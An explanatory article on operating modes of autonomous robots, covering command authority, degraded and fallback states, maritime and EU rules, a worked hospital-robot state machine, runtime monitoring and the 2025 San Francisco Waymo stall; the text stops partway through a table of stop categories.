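# Operating Modes of Autonomous Robots: Authority, Responsibility and Recovery

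## What an operating mode is and what it settles

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements, for minutes or for weeks, without a person steering it. Examples include warehouse carriers, hospital delivery carts, driverless cars, drones and uncrewed ships. None of them runs the same way all the time, and engineers call the different conditions operating modes. A delivery cart may work at full speed in the morning, move slowly at noon because a sensor is weak, stand still after somebody presses its stop button, and return to its charger while a technician steers it with a joystick.

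An operating mode is a named condition of the robot that determines what the robot may do, who may command it, who must act next, and what record its operator keeps for later review. Each change from one mode to another, called a transition, has a trigger and a party entitled to cause it.

Authority is the right to command the robot or change its mode. Responsibility is the duty to see that the robot acts safely, and to answer for it if it does not. Either can be transferred without the other. For example, under the International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, a human master is responsible for an autonomous ship in every mode, even while software steers it.

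### Levels, states and tasks

A machine's level of autonomy is part of its design and does not change when someone switches its operating mode. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as mobile machinery that has an autonomous mode, in which the essential safety functions work across its whole operating area without an operator's constant involvement. A machine stays in this class even while it is parked or a person is driving it, so an investigator cannot tell from the class alone who was in command at the moment of a collision.

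Telling a mode from a momentary software state is harder. *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (Beggs and Tucker, 2014) treats a mode as a set of states and gives the example of a driverless racing car. The car is on the track and far from its rivals in the first mode, close to them in the second, on a collision course in the third, and off the track in the fourth. Its speed and position change constantly while it remains in the first mode. When the gap to the nearest car falls below a set distance, the software switches to the second mode. It must then also track the speeds and sizes of neighbouring cars, and its aim changes to avoiding a crash and overtaking if it can.

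These racing modes classify physical situations, and they overlap because measurements contain errors and a car near the threshold fits two descriptions at once. Overlap is tolerable when choosing a mathematical model but not when assigning authority, because two overlapping modes could put two people in command. Beggs and Tucker also distinguish transitions that the physical system forces from those that the controller chooses according to its orders. This distinction does carry over to authority, where a dead sensor triggers a forced transition and a technician's key triggers a chosen one.

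Some engineers doubt that modes differ from states. On a mailing list for safety engineers in May 2026, Les Chambers proposed banishing the word "mode". Peter Ladkin replied that people who work on autopilots have needed it for 30 years, since studies of "mode confusion", in which a pilot believes the machine is in a different mode from its actual one. Chambers (2026) answered in *The States and Modes debate* that INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineering, treats states and modes as different without rigorously defining the difference. Chambers argued that a mode is structurally just another state, because standard diagrams already allow states inside states.

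Chambers has a good case on structure, and the hospital robot below is an ordinary finite state machine. But Chambers also asked what attribute a mode has that a state lacks, and the four things in the definition supply one. A single mode can include thousands of software states that share the same limits, commander, next duty and record. A one percent drop in battery charge changes the state but leaves the robot in the same mode. The mode does change when command passes from a dispatcher to a technician, even if the robot has not moved.

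A task is the work to be done, which is also distinct from the operating mode. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a robot whose supervising software leads it through a bolting procedure step by step, under either automatic or manual control. The software moves to the next step only after a human operator has validated the last one. After a fault, it returns the system to the last known safe state, from which it can repeat the step or switch to manual control. Switching changes who directs the work, but the bolt and the step stay the same.

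### The four things a mode fixes

An operating mode must first set explicit limits on the robot's speed, area, load and permitted functions. For a robot that has lost some capability, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for a stated capability boundary and rejects the habit of treating the condition as ordinary operation with poorer performance.

Who may command a robot is a separate question from what limits it works under, although designers easily merge the two by assuming that a robot nobody may command has stopped. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on continuous compliance, argues that withdrawing authority and physically stopping are categorically distinct actions. In one response it describes, a robot loses its full authorisation but keeps working within narrower limits. A robot can also stand still while three people each believe they may restart it.

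A mode covers only part of the authority over a robot. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources into six broad categories, which also fit 412 of 448 further requirements. One category covers how authority is allocated while the team is working, and another covers the fixed constraints and human overrides that limit this allocation. Permission to send the cart to ward 6 belongs to the first category and can change with the mode, while the right to press the stop button belongs to the second and should hold in all modes.

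The duty to act comes next. It is the easiest of the four to leave out, because a robot that has stopped safely can seem to need nothing more, even though somebody still has to go to it. Mavridou and colleagues give the example of a human who authorises restarts after failures, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would let work resume only after the fault is gone and authority has been renewed. A duty also needs a deadline. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, requires a bounded handover delay and a defined control transition for human takeover.

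Finally, the mode affects what the robot's log must contain. If a person was driving, a reviewer wants the driver's name and control inputs. If the robot stopped automatically, the reviewer wants the sensor data that triggered the stop. The reviewer always needs the time of each mode change, because without it nobody can tell who was in command when an action occurred. For autonomous ships, IMO asks for logs detailed enough to reconstruct operations completely, including remote operation and automated decisions, and for the logs to be kept for at least 30 days.

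### Modes in existing rules

The MASS Code has the most developed treatment of modes in any of these rules. IMO wrote it because earlier IMO instruments assumed at least a minimum crew on board, as the preamble explains. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), three IMO committees began reviewing their rules for autonomous ships in 2018. The Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, and IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable. It took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" throughout. An experience-building phase will gather data from its use. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a binding code is due to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

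In the Code, modes of operation are the conditions under which a ship's functions operate: autonomously or remotely, with or without persons on board. A description of a mode should identify five items:

- which functions run autonomously and which run under remote operation;
- how those functions are divided among agents, meaning humans or software that perform or supervise control actions;
- how the functions are supervised, and by which agents;
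- where the agents are, on board or remote;
- which other systems and personnel take part in the control action.

The ship's concept of operations, a document that the owner or builder submits for approval, should include the procedures and criteria for changing from one mode to another. The record attached to the safety certificate has a table to fill in for each phase of a voyage, with columns for function, mode, allocation and supervision. So a mode at sea applies to a function and need not cover the whole ship. For example, collision avoidance can run autonomously while a person ashore plans the voyage.

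Of the four things above, the five items deal almost entirely with command. The Code covers limits separately, in the operational envelope, which should state the operational limitations that apply in different modes. The chapter on system design covers logging, with no separate rule for each mode. The Code treats degraded and fallback conditions as "states" rather than modes, so who must act next is partly set out in the predefined fallback response. An owner can therefore complete the table of modes correctly without making clear who goes to the ship when something breaks.

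The Code allows several masters to serve during one voyage, but only one at a time. No two locations may exercise control at once, and the current control location should be clear both on board and in the remote centre. A transfer should involve no loss of control, so the ship should never be without a commander.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation regulates modes through the machine's controls. It covers factory robots and mobile carriers, among other machines, but excludes seagoing vessels. Annex III requires the selected mode to override every other mode except the emergency stop. If modes require different protective measures or working procedures, the manufacturer must either fit a selector that locks in each position, with each position corresponding to a single mode, or use another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator.

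The rule is strictest for work with a guard removed or a protective device disabled. The selector must then simultaneously disable all other modes, allow hazardous functions only while the operator keeps acting on a control, allow them only in reduced-risk conditions, and prevent anyone from triggering them through the machine's sensors. If the manufacturer cannot meet all four requirements, the selector must activate other measures that keep the work zone safe. Where a machine has several control positions, Annex III also requires that using one exclude the use of the others, except for stop controls. For autonomous mobile machinery, a remote supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state.

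The MiR250 is a commercial robot from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) that carries loads of up to 250 kg. MiR (2023) intends it for indoor industrial sites with restricted public access. The manual chapter *Operating the robot* describes three modes, which are selected with a key on the robot. In autonomous mode, the robot carries out programmed missions and continues to do so after the key is removed. In locked mode, nobody can start a mission or drive the robot. Manual mode is for setup, maintenance and deadlocks. One person at a time drives the robot with a joystick and is responsible for the safety of people nearby.

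Manual mode has looser limits than autonomous mode and makes the driver responsible for protection that software otherwise provides. The driver can take the robot into zones that the map forbids and can make it hit obstacles. If the driver mutes the protective fields, the sensor zones that trigger a stop, the robot will not stop for any obstacle it detects.

Turning the key to manual puts the robot into emergency stop. To use the joystick, the driver must then select manual control on a screen and press a Resume button on the robot itself. After a short time without input, the robot returns to emergency stop. The key therefore has three positions, but the robot has at least four conditions that matter to the people around it. A selector can only offer the modes that people choose, but the modes the robot enters by itself need a definition just as much.

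### A worked illustration: the hospital delivery robot

The robot in this example and all its figures are invented. It carries medicines and linen between wards and has five modes. In normal operation (N), every required function works. In degraded operation (D), a function has failed or weakened, in this case the network link, and the robot continues under tighter limits. Fallback (F) is the predefined condition the robot enters when it cannot stay within its approved operating conditions. A person commands an emergency stop (E) to avert danger. In takeover (T), a person drives the robot.

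| Mode | Limits on action | Who holds command | Who must act next | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, normal | 1.2 m/s; all mapped corridors and lifts | Dispatcher at the desk | Dispatcher answers alerts within 2 minutes | Orders, route, mode changes |
| D, degraded | 0.4 m/s; current delivery only; no lifts | Porter on duty, at the robot's panel | Porter meets the robot and checks it within 15 minutes | As normal, plus the failed function and time of failure |
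| F, fallback | No travel; brakes and warning light on | Technician on duty | Technician inspects it within 15 minutes | Sensor data from the previous minute |
| E, emergency stop | No motion; drive power off | Technician on duty | Technician makes the area safe and finds the cause | Button, time, speed, position, sensor data |
| T, takeover | Walking pace, only while the driver holds the control | The person whose key is in the robot | Driver keeps people clear, parks, removes the key | Driver's name, control inputs, start and end |

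Eight events can occur. The next table gives the resulting mode for each combination of event and current mode.

| Event | from N | from D | from F | from E | from T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network drops | D | D | F | E | T |
| Network returns | N | D | F | E | T |
| Obstacle scanner fails | F | F | F | E | T |
| Someone presses a stop button | E | E | E | E | E |
| Technician resets the stop | N | D | F | F | T |
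| Staff member turns the takeover key on | T | T | T | E | T |
| Driver turns the takeover key off | N | D | F | E | F |
| Holder of command signs a release | N | N | N | E | T |

Mathematically, this is a state machine. Let M = {N, D, F, E, T} be the set of modes and V the set of eight events. A transition function δ: M × V → M takes a mode and an event and returns the next mode. For example, δ(N, network drops) = D. Four more functions are defined on M: L(m) gives the limits in mode m, A(m) the holder or holders of command, Q(m) the next duty and K(m) the record. The machine also needs a starting mode, and F is the prudent choice because it keeps a robot that has just been switched on still until someone releases it.

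The first check is that δ has exactly one value for every pair of mode and event. Five modes and eight events make 40 pairs, and only 14 of them change the mode. Designers tend to leave the other 26 blank because nothing seems to happen there. For example, an operator might turn the takeover key during an emergency stop. If the specification has no entry for that pair, a programmer may let the latest command take priority, and the joystick then overrides the stop button. The table specifies that the robot stays in E.

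Software can do this check. In *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw developed a technique that finds missing cases and nondeterminism (one situation leading to two different results) in requirements written as tables. According to *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, running such a check before anyone builds the system saves rework and testing later.

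Some events count only under a condition. Heitmeyer, in *Formal Methods for Specifying, Validating, and Verifying Requirements*, writes such an event as @T(c) WHEN d, which means that c was false before, c is true afterwards, and d holds (¬c ∧ c′ ∧ d). For the hospital robot, c is "the holder of command has signed a release" and d is "the self-test passes, network included". If the network is still down, a signature produces no event and the mode does not change. The designer may regret that a robot with a newly repaired scanner cannot leave fallback under its own control during a network outage. The table has no route from F to D, so someone has to drive the robot.

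When two events happen at nearly the same moment, the order in which the software handles them can determine the robot's mode. If a nurse presses the stop button just as a porter turns the takeover key, the robot ends in E in either order. But if a technician resets the stop just as the porter turns the key, the robot ends in T, with the porter in command, if the software handles the reset first, and in F, with the technician in command, if it handles the key first. The designer needs a rule for this second case.

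The second check is that A gives every mode exactly one holder of command at a time, or |A(m)| = 1 for all m in M. The right to press a stop button is not counted, because everyone has it in every mode. The EU rule on control positions makes the same exception. The table passes this check because each row has one name or role.

A mode can pass this check and still be faulty. Suppose the designer had left the dispatcher in command during degraded operation. The count would still be one, but the robot enters that mode because the network has dropped, and the dispatcher's orders travel over the network. The check must therefore also require that the holder can reach the robot in the conditions that define the mode. Here the porter can do so at the panel, provided that the desk notices the robot's silence and telephones. Assigning command to a role can also cause trouble, because "the porter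 on duty" may be two people or nobody at a change of shift. IMO addresses the equivalent problem at sea by requiring time and procedures for an incoming master to become familiar with the situation before assuming responsibility.

Transitions also take time. When a porter turns the key on a robot moving at 1.2 m/s, the robot must brake before anyone can sensibly drive it, and the table doesn't show who is in command while it brakes. MiR avoids this ambiguity by routing the change through emergency stop. The hospital's designer could do the same, or leave command with the dispatcher until the wheels have stopped.

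Beggs and Tucker add that a system should not enter a mode it cannot leave in an orderly way. The hospital robot satisfies this rule, though narrowly for emergency stop, whose only exit is the technician's reset into fallback.

Neither check can find an event that nobody thought to list. A fire alarm, a flat battery or a lift that stops between floors would each add a row and five more pairs to settle. Beggs and Tucker ask for a method of handling situations that no model in the portfolio covers. The simplest version here is a ninth row for any other fault, which would bring the total to 45 pairs. A robot in N, D or F would go to fallback, and a robot in E or T would stay in that mode.

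## Normal and degraded operation

When the hospital robot lost its network link, it switched from normal to degraded operation and kept delivering at a lower speed. It could continue because its designer had decided in advance that slow travel without a network was acceptable. Such decisions define the operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the whole robot is approved to work.

### The envelope and the functions inside it

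Each function of a robot also has its own operating range, called its operational design domain. A camera may need daylight, and a gripper may handle only loads under 5 kg. In the MASS Code, IMO asks for an envelope that covers the ship as an integrated system and includes the design domains of all relevant functions. The envelope should state the area of operation with its radio coverage and traffic, the weather limits, and the division of tasks between people and software. The documents for a single function should give the conditions in which it works safely, the malfunctions that designers can reasonably foresee, and external limits such as the highest wind speed and waves. The function should also be able to detect whether it is still inside its domain.

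Under the Code, a ship may remain in its envelope after one function has left its domain, as long as the ship as a whole can still operate there. The envelope is therefore larger than the overlap of all the functions' domains, because one function can often cover for another. If a designer defined the envelope as that overlap, any single failure would take the ship out of it.

Let x be the ship's condition at a given moment, including weather, position and the health of its equipment. Let E be the envelope and Dᵢ the design domain of function i. The Code's definitions distinguish four conditions, shown here with an invented cargo ship that watches for traffic with a camera and a radar.

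| Condition | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, all functions working | x in E, and in every Dᵢ | Clear weather; camera and radar both work |
| Degraded state | x in E, but outside at least one Dᵢ | Fog blinds the camera; the ship slows from 14 to 8 knots and relies on radar |
| Fallback state | x outside E; the ship has entered a predefined state | The radar fails too; the ship holds its position and warns other traffic |
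| Unsafe state | x outside E; the ship is in no predefined state | The radar fails too; the ship sails on |

The last two rows describe the same broken equipment but differ in whether the ship has changed its behaviour. A ship can therefore become unsafe because nothing on board detected that the radar had failed. Under the Code, a system is also in an unsafe state if it is exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident. If a ship deviates beyond its fallback state, its operator should activate a contingency plan.

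### Where the Code's terms conflict

IMO defines normal operation as operation within the envelope. A degraded ship is still within its envelope, so it is in normal operation, and the Code's rule on crew size refers to "normal operation (including degraded states)". But IMO also defines a degraded state as a deviation in normal operation, so under these definitions a ship in fog is both operating normally and deviating from normal operation.

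The wide definition helps with crewing, because an owner who works out the crew needed for normal operation has to allow for days when something is broken. But it makes records less useful, because a log entry reading "normal operation, 06:00 to 12:00" could describe a ship that sailed for six hours with a failed sensor. The narrower definition used for the hospital robot, which counts operation as normal only when every required function works, removes the contradiction and makes the log informative.

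The second conflict is in the chapter on system design, which calls for systems that continue "at a reduced performance level (fallback state)" after a failure. Under the Code's definition, a ship enters a fallback state only when it cannot stay within its envelope, and reduced performance within the envelope is a degraded state. The two passages can be partly reconciled because the design chapter concerns individual systems. A steering motor running at half speed might be in its own fallback state while the ship is in a degraded state.

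The label matters because the ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but the paragraph on degraded states has no such provision. An owner who calls the slow steering motor "degraded" might therefore not install a notification for it, unless the separate chapter on alerts calls for one.

### Limits in degraded operation

The Code asks for an envelope that covers all degraded states that designers can reasonably foresee. Its chapter on operational context does not ask for separate limits for each of them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* goes further with its demand for an explicit capability boundary, and gives examples of what such a boundary could contain:

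- a lower speed;
- a smaller working area;
- no use of skills that depend on the failed sensor;
- continuous supervision by a person;
- low-risk tasks only.

Some of these limits follow from physics. Suppose a warehouse carrier travels at 2 m/s, takes half a second to react to an obstacle and then brakes at 1 m/s². It covers 1 m while reacting and 2 m while braking, so it needs 3 m to stop. This is safe while its scanner has a range of 5 m. If dirt on the lens cuts the range to 1.5 m, the speed v must satisfy 0.5v + v²/2 ≤ 1.5, which gives a limit of about 1.3 m/s. The limit would be lower still if a person were walking towards the carrier. If the designer specifies only "reduced speed", whoever is on shift has to work out the limit.

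Other limits depend on what the robot has lost. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that when communication fails or a permission expires, the robot should lose every capability that relied on it but keep controlling balance and braking onboard. New equipment can also require new limits, since a heavier tool changes the braking distance even if nothing has failed.

Somebody must also decide whether the robot may go on working. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns this decision mainly by how quickly it must be made. Automatic protection on the robot handles collisions, loss of balance and dangerous contact, because people react too slowly. People decide when the situation is ambiguous or the work needs permission, provided there is time. High-risk work should not continue unchanged just because nobody has yet identified the fault. At sea, the master should always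 have the means to intervene, and so ultimately decides whether to sail on with a blind camera.

An outside authority can restrict where a whole fleet operates. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the driverless taxi company Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The order removed freeways from the operating envelope of every Waymo car in California, including those without faults.

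### Detecting the need to change mode

Tight limits protect people only if the robot enters the mode that imposes them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore lists five things that designers should specify for every condition a robot monitors, which are the assumption at stake, the signal and how often the robot reads it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. For the carrier with the dirty lens, the assumption is that the scanner detects objects 5 m ahead. The signal might be the share of laser pulses that return, read ten times a second. If that share fell below 80%, the carrier would have to slow to 1.3 m/s within two seconds, and the shift technician would have to clean the lens or take the carrier out of service.

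Sudden faults are easier to detect than a slow decline, which may never cross a threshold because a drifting sensor still produces plausible readings. Indirect signs are often better clues, such as the robot replanning its route more and more often, taking longer over the same task or triggering its safety limits every few minutes.

One established design, the Simplex architecture, builds the change of mode into the control software. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) credits it with pioneering the idea that a thoroughly verified controller can override one that performs better but is less well verified. The less verified, more complex controller drives the robot in ordinary conditions. A monitor repeatedly calculates whether the simpler controller could still keep the robot safe if it took over at the next check. If it could not, the monitor switches control immediately,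 while the simpler controller can still keep the robot safe.

The complex controller may stay in charge only if the simple controller could keep the robot safe from every condition the robot could reach before the monitor's next check. Suppose a cart approaches a wall at a steady 2 m/s and its simple controller can only brake, at 1 m/s². The cart needs 2 m to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the cart travels 0.2 m between checks, so the monitor must switch to the simple controller 2.2 m from the wall. If it checks once a second, it must switch at 4 m. With a slower monitor, the robot therefore leaves normal operation earlier and more often.

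A simple controller that can continue the work at low speed gives the robot a degraded mode, while one that can only brake gives it a fallback state. In both cases, Simplex guards against errors in the complex controller but not against bad information that reaches all parts of the system. If the distance sensor reports 6 m when the wall is 1 m away, the monitor does not switch to the simple controller. A second sensor helps only if it fails independently, but sensors often share a clock, a power supply or a calibration procedure. Simplex also does not specify who takes command after the switch.

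### A simulated test of monitoring

Qin and colleagues tested how much a robot gains from monitoring during execution, rather than from checks beforehand. They simulated a robot arm on a mobile base with six skills, such as grasping and inspecting an area. The robot worked under four sets of rules, ranging from a relaxed simulation setting to a space shared with people. In half of the trials, the robot attempted something it had no authority to do, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, it began a permitted action and the simulator then introduced one of six equally likely problems: excessive force, excessive speed, too many retries, a failed result, entry into a forbidden zone, or a person coming close.

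They compared their own design, a separate software layer that checks requests and then monitors the action, with five baselines. One had no checks, one applied fixed rules before each action, and one built safety checks into each skill. The other two imitated published systems: AutoRT, which screens proposed tasks against a written "constitution", and RoboGuard, which checks a plan twice, with stricter limits the second time. They ran each method through 1,000 randomised trials per task, in five batches of 200.

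| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Problems detected during execution | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
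| Separate layer with monitoring | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The filters blocked unauthorised actions as well as the new design did. The set-up guaranteed that they would detect nothing afterwards, because they have no component that monitors actions in progress. The checks inside each skill are the informative comparison for detection because they run during the action.

The 61.3% also comes mostly from the simulation's inputs. The monitor detects problems at random with a preset probability, called its sensitivity, rather than by analysing sensor data. The four sets of rules used sensitivities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.60. Qin and colleagues attribute the slightly higher result to repeated checks, since a later check may catch a problem that an earlier one missed. With sensitivity s and k independent checks, the chance of catching a problem at least once is 1 − (1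 − s)ᵏ, so five checks at s = 0.3 would catch 83% of problems. On a real robot the checks are seldom independent. For example, a lens that is too dirty to show a person now will still be too dirty a tenth of a second later.

The fall in unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2% may partly reflect how unsafe continuations were counted. The shares for detection and unsafe continuation add up to 100% for every baseline but only 83.5% for the monitored robot, so about a sixth of its problems were neither detected nor counted as unsafe. A second experiment, in which Qin and colleagues gave all four sets of rules the same sensitivity and raised it step by step from 0 to 1, suggests why. The two shares add up to 79.6% at every published setting up to 0.6, and to 96.4% at 0.8 and 1. This rise of 16.8 points is almost exactly the share of problems in which a person came close (one-sixth), and the monitor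 responds to people only when its sensitivity is above 0.7. It seems that the count of unsafe continuations left out people whom the monitor was set to ignore. If every missed problem counts as unsafe continuation, the monitored robot scores 38.7%, a smaller but still clear improvement on the 64.9% for checks inside each skill.

The same threshold explains the weakest result, a detection rate of 24.8% for people coming close. Qin and colleagues say they deliberately chose to ignore people outside shared spaces. This choice is risky because a person walking into an area meant to be empty should end normal operation.

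The second experiment was meant to show the trade-off between detection and continuation. At zero sensitivity, the monitor detected nothing, and 79.6% of problems continued unsafely. At 0.5, it detected 39.6%, and 40.0% continued unsafely. At full sensitivity, it detected 96.4%, and none continued unsafely. Full sensitivity was therefore best on both measures. The argument against it is false alarms, which Qin and colleagues cite in defence of their lower settings but did not measure for the monitor. They found that the checks before execution never blocked a legitimate request, but warn that a real deployment, with less clear-cut rules, would not match this.

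A monitor can also fail outright. The designer must decide whether the robot should then continue unmonitored or halt. Qin and colleagues chose to halt it by default, and accepted that halting could itself cause harm in a time-critical task.

### The cost of false alarms

Real faults are rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot develops one real fault per 1,000 hours of work, and its monitor detects 95% of real faults but also raises one false alarm every 50 hours. In 1,000 hours, the robot changes mode an average of 0.95 times because of real faults and 20 times because of false alarms. About 95% of its mode changes (20 / 20.95) are therefore unnecessary.

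Detecting more real faults would barely reduce the share of needless mode changes. Even if the monitor caught every fault, that share would still be 20 / 21, or about 95%. For even half of the mode changes to be justified, the engineers would have to cut false alarms by a factor of 21, to about one per 1,050 hours. At the current rate, staff overseeing a fleet of 200 such robots would see about four mode changes an hour, nearly all of them needless, and could easily learn to dismiss them without reading them.

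A second, independent check reduces needless mode changes. If it confirms 95% of real faults and 10% of false alarms, the robot changes mode about 0.9 times per 1,000 hours for real faults and twice for false alarms. The needless share of mode changes falls to 69%, but the share of real faults that the robot misses rises from 5% to almost 10%.

The other remedy is to reduce the time and labour that each change of mode takes. If each false alarm stops the robot until a technician has spent 15 minutes on it, 20 false alarms per 1,000 hours take five hours of labour. If each one only makes the robot drive slowly for two minutes while it tests itself, they result in 40 minutes of slow travel and no labour. This is a strong practical argument for having a degraded mode. If a robot's only alternative to normal operation is a full stop, its engineers are under pressure to lower the monitor's sensitivity,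 and real faults then go unnoticed.

### The San Francisco power cut

A change of mode that causes little trouble for one robot can cause problems when hundreds make it at once. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation of PG&E, the local power company, cut electricity to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car first requested confirmation from remote staff that it should proceed. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked during smaller outages. This time, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed.

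The cars idled while they waited for an answer, as described in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A city 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo eventually paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

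The size of the stoppage is less certain. SFCTA and KQED both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED adds that they were out of action for two minutes or more. But only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so the larger figure probably counts stoppages, with some cars stopping several times. In January 2026, Waymo told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but it declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). San Francisco conceded in a filing to those regulators that its own records cannot fully show the effect on emergency response.

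The waiting cars are hard to classify as normal or degraded. None of the accounts attributes the waiting to a broken sensor or computer, and Waymo had planned for dark signals, so they lay within the envelope. But a car that must ask for remote help before it crosses is working under a tighter limit than usual, so this is effectively a degraded mode. The limit was based on the assumption that somebody would answer promptly, which proved wrong. The envelope for such a car should therefore include a maximum waiting time for remote help, and the designer should specify what the car does when that time runs out, for example pulling over out of the traffic lane.

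A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote help system treats each car as independent.

### Staff shared between robots

Shared staff can run out quickly when robots need help more often. Suppose 200 robots each need one minute of help per hour. Together they need 200 minutes per hour, which occupies 200 / 60 = 3.3 people. Now suppose a power cut makes each robot request help every four minutes. The fleet then makes 50 requests a minute and needs 50 people, even though each request still takes one minute to answer.

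An operator would need more than 3.3 people because requests come at irregular intervals. If they arrive at random and vary in length as standard queueing theory assumes, about two-thirds of robots have to wait with a team of four, and the average delay across all requests is about a minute. With a team of six, 15% have to wait, and the average delay falls to about three seconds. A team of six therefore looks generous on an ordinary day.

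During the power cut, the same six people can still answer six requests a minute. With 200 robots in the queue or on the road, each robot gets an answer once every 33 minutes, then drives for three minutes before it needs help again. At any moment, about 18 robots are driving, six are receiving help and 176, nearly nine-tenths of the fleet, are standing still and blocking the road.

KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. If each confirmation took one minute and each of the 829 cars in the affected area asked for one every 12 minutes, the requests would have occupied all 70 operators, leaving none for other cities. At the city's hearing that month, Waymo attributed the delays to a surge in requests, but its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company can increase remote assistance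 as demand rises. Another representative could not say how many staff Waymo had added to handle surges.

IMO's Code was written for ships, but two of its provisions are relevant to this problem. The first is that safety measures should account for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. A power cut is such an event for any fleet that depends on traffic lights. The second is that if a remote centre is approved to control one ship, adding another may require a review of the assumptions behind that approval. A robotaxi company that adds cars without such a review can leave its envelope even if the cars themselves are unchanged.

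Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This shortens the queue, but it removes a human check in the conditions for which Waymo had introduced it. The alternative is to put the whole fleet into a degraded mode when the queue exceeds a set length. The company would then stop accepting passengers and send cars to park before the streets filled up. Waymo did pause its service on 20 December, but only as the outage persisted and officials were urging residents to stay off the streets.

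More information about power cuts does not help with mass stoppages that have other causes. On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends judging a task by the energy needed both to complete it and to recover safely. A taxi sent to a fireworks display would therefore need enough charge to sit in a jam and still drive out. Later that month Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported.

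## Emergency stops and fallback states

When a robot can no longer work even in degraded operation, it usually stops. Stops differ in who ordered them and in whether the motors still have power afterwards, though they may look the same to a bystander.

As with the hospital robot, a person commands an emergency stop to avert danger, and a robot enters its predefined fallback state when it cannot stay within its operating envelope. The fallback state is usually a standstill, but a ship may hold its position under power and a drone may circle. A safety function triggers a protective stop automatically.

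| | Who or what triggers it | Example on the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Anyone who can reach a stop button | A nurse sees a drip line caught in a wheel and presses the button |
| Protective stop | A safety function | A visitor steps in front of the robot and the scanner halts it |
| Fallback state | Monitoring software, or a person entitled to request it | The scanner fails; the robot brakes and turns on its warning light |

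A protective stop does not have to change the operating mode. If a delivery robot stops for a visitor in its path, it can continue once the visitor has moved, with the same limits and the same dispatcher in command. An emergency stop always changes the mode, because somebody has noticed a danger that the robot may have missed. The robot must then wait for a person to reset it.

Passengers in road vehicles can also request a fallback state. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a way for occupants to request a "minimal risk manoeuvre". The manoeuvre ends in a "minimal risk condition", defined as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman notes that the risk in such a state need not be minimal in any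 objective sense. Some road rules instead use the term "mitigated risk condition", which implies only that the risk has been reduced.

### Stop categories and motor power

*ARC-2* summarises the three stop categories defined in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The categories differ in when the motors lose power.

| Category | First step | Second step | Final condition |
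|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts motor power at once | The machine coasts or its brakes halt it | No power |
| 1 | The controller slows the machine, using motor power | The control system cuts power once motion has ended | No power |
| 2 | The controller slows the machine, using motor power | Power stays on | Motors can hold the position |

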